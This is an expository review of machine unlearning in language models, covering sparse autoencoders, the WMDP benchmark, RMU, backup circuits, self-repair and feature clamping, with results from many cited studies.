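# How reliably knowledge can be unlearned when it is spread across a language model

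## Unlearning, model components and internal features

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. In a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text from an enormous number of examples, the information might be a private person's phone number, the text of a copyrighted novel, or laboratory know-how that would help somebody build a biological weapon. Developers cannot find and delete this information like a row in a database, because training produces billions of numbers, called weights, and there is no index of which weights hold which fact.

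An unlearning task starts with two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behavior should not change. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) gives four criteria for success. The model's outputs on prompts from the forget set should differ greatly from its original answers. Its outputs should also differ greatly on related prompts that were not used in unlearning, such as paraphrases. Its outputs on the retain set should stay close to the originals. Finally, unlearning should take less computation than retraining the model on cleaned data.

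A stricter standard takes retraining as the ideal. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining without the forget set guarantees this, so *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls it exact unlearning. *SoK* also gives a formal standard for methods that only approximate retraining. For any set S of possible weight values, the probability that unlearning produces a model in S may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small constant ζ, and the same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When ε and ζ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of models.

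Retraining large language models is too expensive, so nearly all practical work is approximate. It starts from the finished model and changes it, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. A model changed this way could meet the first of the four criteria by declining to answer, without meeting the formal definition, which concerns the weights themselves.

### The parts of a transformer

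Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. These numbers, called activations, differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights that produce them stay fixed once training ends. An intervention can change either, but a change to the activations lasts only as long as somebody keeps applying it.

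The network is a stack of layers, 18 of them in the first Gemma 2B, a small Google model that unlearning researchers often use. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

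Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and each pair of brackets holds what one layer contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

In each bracket, Attn is the output of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give other positions and brings in information from them in that proportion. MLP is the output of a multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons, and an active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its activation. Roughly, attention heads move and combine information, while MLP blocks transform it and often supply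 stored facts. A "component" is any part of the model that an editor can change separately, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a single weight.

A behaviour usually depends on several components together. These components and the connections that carry information between them form a subnetwork called a circuit. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together continue a repeated pattern. The first head attaches information to each token about the token before it. The second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

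Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by whether it reproduces the model's performance on a set of test prompts. This is a reasonable test for explaining a behaviour but a weaker guide to removing it, because a circuit can be sufficient to produce the behaviour without being the only route to it. Barez and colleagues list among the limits of the field that an analysis may find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same result.

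### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so switching it off disturbs all of them. Unlearning might be a matter of finding the right neurons and switching them off if each one stood for a single concept, but most do not.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents something. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the effect in networks small enough to draw. In one experiment, a tiny network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, while the experimenters varied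 how rare the features were. Rare features seldom occurred together, so overlapping directions caused little interference, and the network learned to represent more than two features. Each neuron is one axis of such a space, so it responds to several features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts neurons that respond to several concepts, but Barez and colleagues point to work in which such neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

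If concepts correspond to directions, one would like a list of the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to produce one. Researchers train it on activations from one place in the model, often the residual stream after a certain layer, and it rewrites each activation vector h as

h = Σᵢ fᵢ(h) vᵢ + b + ε(h)

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector of length one that gives the direction of feature i. The number fᵢ(h) is the feature's activation, or how strongly the feature is present in h. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every input. The error, ε(h), is the part of h that the other terms don't reproduce.

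Training reduces the error and penalizes using many features at once, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any given token. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which about 59 were active on an average token. Many features have a recognizable subject. One they studied, from another SAE, responded to text about natural selection, mutations and adaptation.

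To edit a model through an SAE, one changes some of the fᵢ, recomputes h, and runs the later layers on the result. Leaving out the error term makes the model much worse at predicting text. When Farrell and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 2B, the successor of Gemma 2B, with plain SAE reconstructions, the model's loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.86 in the base version and 0.89 in the chat version. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A rise of that size means that the model typically gives the correct token less than half the probability it did before.) The alternative is to compute the error before editing the features and add it back afterwards, as *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, does in several of its evaluations. But then the edit doesn't change any information about the target topic that is in the error.

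Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error that remains when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that a linear function of the activation could predict between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Pure noise would not be predictable in this way, so the result suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn large parts of the activation space. Larger SAEs reduce the error, but they have high error on largely the same passages as smaller ones, and the trend does not suggest that the error would fall to zero.

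One test in *SAEBench* gives a small hint that an SAE's error can contain the information an editor wants to change. The test tries to make a model place Paris in Japan while leaving its language as French. Adding the error back made these edits work worse, often lowering the score by about 0.02, as one would expect if the error still contained some information about the real Paris. This is far from showing that any particular SAE's error contains a particular hazardous fact, but it does mean that one can't conclude a concept has left the activation just because all its known features are zero.

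### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence about unlearning through features comes from a single benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help people who want to cause harm. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

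For biology, the forget set is a collection of research papers and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia. These questions are used only to test the model after unlearning. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy, and researchers usually treat a fall towards that level as a sign of success. They check for side effects with a second test, MMLU, which covers a wide range of school and university subjects.

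A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. The first Gemma 2B answers 560 of the WMDP-Bio questions (44 percent) correctly, and some of those answers must be guesses. Farrell and colleagues therefore gave the model each question in all 24 possible orderings of its four options and kept only the 172 questions it got right every time. Muhamed and colleagues applied the same filter to Gemma 2 2B and kept 522. The filter also removes questions that a model gets right only because it favours one letter, since a model that always chose A would be right in only 6 of the 24 orderings.

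Scores on the filtered questions are not directly comparable with scores on the whole benchmark. The unedited model scores 100 percent on the filtered questions by construction, so the edited model's score can drop further.

Questions that pass the filter may not test knowledge of biology. When Farrell and colleagues showed Gemma 2B only the answer options, it still picked the correct one in every ordering for 39 of the 172 questions. Test-taking tricks help because the longest option is correct in 42 percent of WMDP-Bio questions, and "All of the above" is usually correct where it appears. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) introduces a version of WMDP-Bio that leaves out 405 questions open to such shortcuts and keeps 868.

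The 25 percent target assumes that models learned the answers from the kind of text in the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) reports a crude check of this assumption, which searched the forget texts for any longer keyword from each correct answer. The search found a match for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences of wording. A model that had lost everything in the forget set might therefore still answer a fair number of questions from what it had learned elsewhere. By the retraining standard, that would be a complete success even if the model scored well above chance.

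### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Li and colleagues published the benchmark together with a fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has become a common baseline for feature-based methods. RMU trains on the activations at one chosen layer. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a large vector c·u, where u is a random direction fixed at the start and c is a scaling constant. This is meant to make the activations hard for later layers to use. RMU also keeps the activations for retain-set text close to those of the original model. Training updates only the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

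On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and on MMLU from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. On the stricter filtered questions, Muhamed and colleagues measured a fall from 100 to 50 percent in Gemma 2 2B. Farrell and colleagues found that after RMU, the first-generation Gemma 2B chose option A on 62 percent of the questions, up from 25 percent. RMU seems to have at least partly disrupted how the model answers questions, which could lower its score even if it retained the biology knowledge.

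RMU's training objective has no term for deleting a fact. It rewards useless activations at one layer, and the method changes the weights of only three layers. When an edited model fails to answer a question, the knowledge may have been suppressed, so that the model still contains it but no longer shows it, or removed, so that the information is gone from the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Boglioni and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for measuring only outputs, which cannot show whether knowledge was suppressed or removed.

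## The ways one piece of knowledge can be spread through a model

When an editor switches off one component and the model still gives the right answer, the component may have had nothing to do with the answer, or it may have only partly supported it. Another component may hold a second copy of the knowledge, or later layers may have made up for the loss. Each case calls for a different edit, and the editor can't tell from the output alone which one applies.

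### Sums, backups and joint requirements

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of three kinds of logic gate. Each gate is a component that receives signals from several earlier components. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so the others are backups. In an AND gate, every input is necessary. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a separate amount to a total.

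| A | B | OR gate | AND gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | works | works | A's share plus B's share |
| removed | present | works | fails | B's share |
| present | removed | works | fails | A's share |
| removed | removed | fails | fails | nothing |

To stop an OR gate, an editor must remove every input, while removing any one input stops an AND gate. To stop an ADDER gate, the editor must remove enough of the inputs' combined contribution that the right answer no longer scores highest.

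Recall of simple facts seems to fit the ADDER pattern. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined it on a small dataset and found several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer, though none was sufficient alone. This differs from an AND gate because the remaining contributions may still be enough when one mechanism is removed.

To find the gates in a real model, Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters (weights). The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They also wrote versions in which a different name replaced the second "John", so that "Mary" was no longer the clear answer.

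They then tested the connections between components in two ways. In noising, the model reads the original sentence while one connection carries the signal from the altered sentence. This detects inputs to AND and ADDER gates but misses inputs to OR gates, because the other inputs can still activate an OR gate. In denoising, the model reads the altered sentence while one connection carries the signal from the original. This detects inputs to OR and ADDER gates but misses inputs to AND gates, because an AND gate needs all its inputs. A connection is therefore an AND input if only noising detects it, an OR input if only denoising does, and an ADDER input if both do.

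As a check, the researchers removed one or two random inputs of the same gate. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The check isn't fully independent, because noising had already sorted the connections by how much losing one matters. But the researchers also found that the inputs of OR gates almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates typically combined components with different functions.

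OR gates help explain why a circuit that reproduces a behaviour can be a poor guide to removing that behaviour. The smallest such circuit needs every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate, so deleting that circuit leaves the other OR inputs in place.

In the same task, earlier researchers identified three attention heads that help copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. In the intact model, the right name's logit (the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities) was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main heads reduced this margin only to 2.29, because the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their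 separate effects.

Backups like these are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues proved that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in how sensitive the output is to it, and in having no effect when removed alone. Their method therefore removes the main heads first and then looks for components whose removal now matters more than it did before. Given a random backup and a random other head, it ranked the backup higher about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

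However, the editor must already know the main heads. The method was also much less precise in a broader test that compared its rankings with how much each head actually compensated. The average rank agreement across twelve cases was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

### A worked example

The choice of edit matters when several components' contributions to an answer's score add up. Suppose three components add 4, 3 and 2 to the right answer's score, for a total of 9, and the model gives the right answer whenever that score is above 3.

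| Edit | Calculation | Score | Does the right answer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 + 2 | 9 | yes |
| Set the largest to zero | 0 + 3 + 2 | 5 | yes |
| Set the largest to zero, and later layers restore half the loss | 5 + 2 | 7 | yes |
| Halve all three | 2 + 1.5 + 1 | 4.5 | yes |
| Scale all three to 0.3 of their size | 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 | 2.7 | no |
| Force the largest to −3 | −3 + 3 + 2 | 2 | no |

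Removing the largest component fails, although it supplies almost half of the total score. Halving all three components removes slightly more of the score and also fails. The last two edits both make the model give a wrong answer. Scaling does this by weakening every contribution, while forcing the largest component to −3 leaves the other two intact and cancels part of what they add. Blocking that negative signal therefore raises the score to 5 and brings back the right answer.

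Both successful edits also depend on later layers not compensating for the loss. If those layers restored half of it, the score would be 5.85 instead of 2.7 after scaling and 5.5 instead of 2 after forcing the largest component negative, and the model would still give the right answer in both cases.

### Compensation by later layers

Compensation is a change in what the rest of the network contributes after an edit. A dormant backup is one source, but some other sources don't involve a second copy of the knowledge.

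McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurements in *The Hydra Effect*. They used a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with the output the same layer had produced on a different prompt. This removes the relevant information while keeping the activations fairly realistic.

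A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the top token's logit without passing through any later layer. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenters replace that output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the edit might also disrupt later layers.

When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. For layer 23, the compensation was nearly proportional to the removed contribution, and a straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variance. But on average the compensation was incomplete.

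A small model in the same paper shows why an edit without any effect is hard to interpret. Let x be a component's output, which normally equals its input u, and let the network's output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is the response of later components. If f = −x, later components always erase x, and y is zero with or without the edit. If instead f is zero when x = u and equals u otherwise, later components replace x only when it is missing, and y is always u. In both cases, setting x to zero changes nothing. In the first case, however, the component's contribution never reached the output, and in the second the contribution reached it and has a substitute. An unlearning method would have to remove the substitute as well.

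Removing a whole layer is a drastic edit, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads and measured the results on ordinary text, about a million tokens for many of their models. They studied several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and defined self-repair as

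self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it more than made up for removing the head, so that the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

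Part of the repair came from normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the new value, and only normalization responds to the edit, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

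A ratio S/S′ of 1.02 would add 0.3 to a logit of 15. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this mechanism makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on all the tokens they examined when they set the head's output to zero (zero ablation), and on 91 percent of them when they replaced it with the head's output from other text. They advise against zero ablation partly for this reason.

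Another part of the compensation came from neurons that counteract the head in the intact model. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If an editor removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. Neither this mechanism nor normalization requires another component to store the same knowledge, so the size of the compensation is a poor guide to how many copies of a fact a model contains.

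Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair would have a single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the task of judging whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these main neurons step by step from their normal activations towards the ones they have for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. Most contributions followed a straight line:

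E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint, where the main neurons don't distinguish true from false, and −1 when their activations have fully changed to the opposite ones. "Own" is the contribution at the midpoint, and γ is a fixed slope. When γ is negative, a strong signal from the main neurons makes the contribution smaller, often below zero, and weakening the signal makes it larger. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On this account, no part of the model has to detect the damage, because the edit weakens an opposition that was already there.

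Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalization, far below the estimate of 30 percent. The two numbers may not conflict, because changing one or two neurons to realistic values probably changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output does. A bigger limitation is that Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, with a one-word answer. If the same linear relationship held for knowledge that an editor wants to remove, pushing harder against a component would also produce more compensation, at least within the range where the relationship is linear.

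Removing attention heads can both strengthen their backups and weaken the heads that oppose them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied Pythia-410M by removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so.

The response also depends on what the editor removed, not only on how much damage the edit did. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the original three by the size of the disturbance, and repeated their search for backups. The true backups no longer stood out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed.

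### Whether memorized text has neurons of its own

These experiments mostly concern short answers, but an unlearning request may be about a particular passage, such as a page of a novel or somebody's address. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether a model stores each such passage in its own set of neurons.

Researchers first trained a model to memorize a new sentence while updating only the output weights of a randomly chosen 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons, so they knew which neurons a search should find. Their best search method could find most of them. In Pythia-6.9B, when the method was limited to selecting 0.5 percent of all neurons, its selection included 82 percent of the updated ones.

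Next, the researchers collected 505 passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorized during its original training. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could reproduce the next 48 almost word for word. For each passage, they set the most relevant 0.5 percent of MLP neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest. The share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on the other memorized passages. Removing random neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. Zeroing only 0.1 percent of the neurons did less harm to the other passages (3.8 points) but also erased much less of the target (29.2 points).

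The neurons were therefore much more important to the target passage than to others, but they were not specific to it. In GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the search failed to find the neurons specific to a passage or the model uses the same neurons for several related passages.

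One experiment tested whether GPT2-XL stores a passage in a single layer. It compared removing 0.1 percent of the neurons in each of 47 layers with removing the same total number from one layer. Spreading the removal over all the layers erased more of the passage than concentrating it in any single layer except the first, where removal also did great harm to other passages.

One search method scored every neuron by the damage from removing it alone, but the neurons it chose were not the best set to remove together. Some neurons may act as backups for others, in which case testing one at a time would underestimate their importance, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

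Later work has not settled where memorized text is stored. In one account reviewed in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), some tokens in the prompt act as triggers, the lower layers use them to encode important tokens of the continuation, and the model fills the gaps with its general language ability. The memory of a paragraph would then be spread over many triggers and mixed with ordinary language skills. The review also describes *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), whose main result linked memorization in GPT-Neo 125M to an attention head in the lower layers. But another experiment reduced memorization by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers.

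Where a model stores knowledge may depend on what it has learned. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained models to memorize wrong labels in classification tasks. Several layers together gradually moved each example towards its wrong label. The deeper layers mattered more for this memorization in tasks where the model generalized better to new examples.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* reports a more optimistic result. Its method, BalancedSubnet, locates weights associated with memorized text and removes the text while preserving performance on the target tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chang and colleagues, who measured whether a model kept other passages it had memorized. A model can lose those passages while keeping its performance on a task.

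Even if a passage of text had its own neurons, that would not show that a fact does too. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a text from knowing a fact, which can appear in many different wordings in the training data and in the model's output.

### Why some examples are harder to forget

If knowledge can be arranged in such different ways, the same unlearning method should work better on some examples than on others. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these differences from circuits. Most of their results come from TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about fictitious authors.

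They first ran a simple unlearning method in order to find examples that it easily erased and examples that survived it. From the original model, they extracted one typical circuit for the easy group and one for the hard group. They could then compare the circuit of any other example with both:

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

Here s_E is the example's similarity to the easy circuit, and s_H is its similarity to the hard one. The score is 0 when the example's circuit exactly matches the easy circuit and 1 when it exactly matches the hard one.

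The researchers used the score to assemble easier and harder forget sets, then applied the same unlearning methods to each. They measured success on a scale of 0 to 100 that rises as the model's answers resemble the original ones less. Across the four methods in the paper's main results, the standard forget set averaged 57.8, the hard set 14.1 points lower and the easy set 3.3 points higher. The difference varied a great deal between methods. Choosing the easy set gained 7 points with one method and only 0.3 with another. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more harm to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

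Easy examples tended to share a few heavily used connections, mostly between MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. Hard examples used more varied connections, with more in late layers, some leading directly to the output, and some passing through attention heads. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an editor can erase an easy example by disrupting a few connections, but that erasing a hard one requires coordinated changes in many places.

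This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by editing those connections. The score also depends partly on unlearning results, because the two typical circuits come from examples that had already proved easy or hard to unlearn in a trial run. When the researchers based the circuits on a different unlearning method, the new scores correlated at 0.76 with the old ones, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the choice of method.

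A more basic difficulty is that a list of connections doesn't show how they combine. If a hard example relied on twenty connections, unlearning it would require removing only one of them if they formed an AND gate, but all twenty if they formed an OR gate. Cheng and colleagues found their circuits with a gradient-based approximation. Chen and colleagues analysed a simple version of this approach and found that its usual noising form detects no OR inputs. The circuits found for the hard examples may therefore leave out some of the backup connections that make those examples hard to forget.

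## Setting features to zero or forcing them negative

Because an SAE writes an activation as a sum, an editor can change one feature by changing one term. Suppose the feature has direction v and activation f, and the editor replaces f with f′ while leaving the other features, the offset and the error as they were. The activation h becomes

h′ = h + (f′ − f)v

Zero ablation sets f′ to 0, which subtracts exactly what the feature contributed. Negative clamping sets f′ to −c, where c is positive. A third option sets f′ to the feature's average activation on ordinary text. The table shows what each edit adds to h when the feature is strongly or weakly active, assuming an average of 0.1.

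| Edit | f′ | Added when f = 5 | Added when f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5v | −0.5v |
| Replacement by the average | 0.1 | −4.9v | −0.4v |
| Negative clamping | −20 | −25v | −20.5v |

Since v has length one, zeroing moves the activation by 5 and clamping moves it by 25. The first 5 units of the clamp remove the feature's term, and the other 20 add a vector pointing the opposite way. The SAE never gives a feature a negative activation, so this opposing term never appears in its description of natural text.

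Replacing f with its average instead of zero makes little difference for most SAE features, because they are inactive on most tokens and their averages are therefore close to zero. The choice matters more for neurons and attention heads, whose usual output can be far from zero.

Zeroing removes more from a strong activation than from a weak one, while clamping to a negative value shifts both by nearly the same amount. Farrell and colleagues applied the clamp wherever f was above zero, so a barely active feature was shifted almost as much as a strongly active one, and an inactive feature was left unchanged. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the threshold slightly above zero so that faint activations would not trigger the clamp.

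The difference in size could by itself explain why clamping works where zeroing fails. Muhamed and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, zeroing a feature has an effect on the model's output that grows with the square of the feature's activation, f². One assumption is that the output responds linearly to the feature between zero and its observed activation. If the response stayed linear below zero, which the proof does not cover, clamping a feature from 5 to −20 would have 25 times the effect of zeroing it.

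When an editor changes several features, the changes add up. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes zeroing a set of features as subtracting the sum of their contributions from the activation vector h. If ten features each have an activation of 5 and their directions are at right angles, zeroing them all moves h by about 16, and clamping them all at −20 moves it by about 79.

Even zeroing a feature does not remove everything along v. SAE directions overlap, so other features and the error can also have components along v. Removing those too requires subtracting the activation's whole component along v, which is called directional ablation.

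### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues tested these edits on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. They trained an SAE on layer 9 of the model's 18 and studied feature 9163, which responds to natural selection, mutations and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of WMDP-Bio text and 2.6 on the same amount of web text.

They chose a WMDP-Bio question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct option, A, is that human activities exert selective pressure, and the feature was active mainly on its words. They then clamped the feature at values from 0 down to −200 and recorded the probability of each answer.

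With the clamp at 0, nothing noticeable changed, and the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. The probabilities changed very little down to −5. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, and at about −18 to −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The loss on web text barely rose over this range, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not fall until the clamp went beyond −30. Stronger clamps left the four probabilities roughly constant but increased the loss by several orders of magnitude, though from a tiny starting value.

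The answer therefore changed only when the feature was clamped almost twice as far below zero as it ever rose above zero. The model was also confident in its new answer, option C, which states that captive bats are more prone to infection because of their lower resistance to antibiotics. A model that had simply lost the relevant biology would have no obvious reason to be so sure of this.

According to Farrell and colleagues, a model should start guessing if such an edit destroys the knowledge, so its answers should change when the options are reordered. If the edit instead replaces the knowledge with something else, the model should be consistently wrong. The edit made the model fail on 19 of the 24 orderings of this question, close to the 18 expected from guessing. For other features and questions, the number of failed orderings ranged from 2 to 24.

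They also clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Clamping some of them had no effect, and clamping others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only clamping the biology features changed the answer with few side effects.

The paper concludes that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary, citing this experiment as evidence. But the experiment covers only one feature and one question, which is enough to show that zeroing can fail but not that it generally does.

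### Ten, twenty and fifty features

For a broader test, Farrell and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a layer 3 SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public SAE collection. They discarded features that were active too often on Wikipedia text (on more than 1 percent of tokens, for example), ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology forget set, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. They reported the number of test questions as 1,522 out of 1,273, which is a misprint. Muhamed and colleagues later gave the number as 522.

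Clamping 10 features worked best because, for a similar amount of unlearning, it added less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference on MMLU. The researchers also compared clamping with RMU, which they ran with several layers and settings. Both methods could lower WMDP-Bio accuracy by similar amounts, but clamping hurt MMLU performance more, while RMU added more loss on web text.

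This split makes sense if the clamps rarely act on web text but do heavy damage when they act. Muhamed and colleagues retested Farrell and colleagues' method on the same model, and their results fit this explanation. They considered only settings that kept at least 99 percent of the original MMLU accuracy. The method lowered accuracy on the filtered WMDP-Bio questions from 100 to 59.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for RMU. All of its MMLU errors were in human aging, which is closer to biology than the other three subjects tested (history, geography and computer science).

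Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to clamp by ranking them by average squared activation instead of how often they were active. At the same clamp strengths, this gave 8 percent lower WMDP-Bio accuracy on average, with similar MMLU accuracy.

On the first Gemma 2B, Farrell and colleagues preferred another ranking. For each question, they measured how sensitive the correct answer's lead was to a small movement along v, then multiplied the result by f. This gives a linear estimate of how much of the lead would disappear if the feature were set to zero. They then clamped the 20 highest-ranked features at −20, one at a time, to see which ones changed the answer. They also found it useful to leave out the features, about 3 to 5 percent, that greatly increased the loss without improving unlearning.

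### Replacing the direction with a random one

A clamp may lower accuracy on biology questions without affecting the model's biology knowledge. The SAE feature's activation determines when the edit happens, and the feature's direction determines what the edit adds. If the activation distinguishes biology from other text well enough, adding any large vector might ruin the model's answers to biology questions without changing its behavior on other text.

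*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) found that a Zephyr-7B model trained with RMU adds a large, essentially random vector to its activations when it processes hazardous text. Removing that direction throughout the network restored about 71 percent of the accuracy the model had lost on WMDP-Bio.

Farrell and colleagues therefore paired each biology feature with a random one. Whenever the biology feature was active, they clamped its random partner to a large negative value instead, which kept the trigger the same and changed only the direction.

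In Gemma 2 2B, random directions produced much weaker unlearning and added more loss than the biology directions did, so the biology directions must have done more than cause general disruption. They might have cancelled biology information supplied by other features, or pushed the activation in a direction that later layers are especially sensitive to. Either could happen without removing any knowledge from the model, and Farrell and colleagues note that the original knowledge is still in the weights.

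In the first Gemma 2B, clamping random directions worked as well as clamping the biology directions, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence that the biology directions carried biology knowledge. A good trigger and a large disturbance are enough to explain it.

Feature 9163 changed the answer to the bat question in this same model, with the SAE at the same layer. The earlier test with other active features does not rule out disruption, because it changed both the trigger and the direction. A random feature may do more damage elsewhere simply because it is active on more kinds of text.

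The experiment on Gemma 2 2B used layer 3 and features chosen by how often they were active, while the one on the first Gemma 2B used layer 9 and features chosen for their effect on answers and their lack of side effects. Either of these differences, or the difference between the models, could explain why the direction mattered in only one experiment.

Khoriaty and colleagues found that a direction unrelated to biology can work very well even in Gemma 2 2B. They used the base version, with an SAE at layer 7, and compared two kinds of clamp. One forced five virus and disease features to −300 when they were active. The other forced a different feature, associated with refusing requests, to −500 when any of ten mostly health-related features was active.

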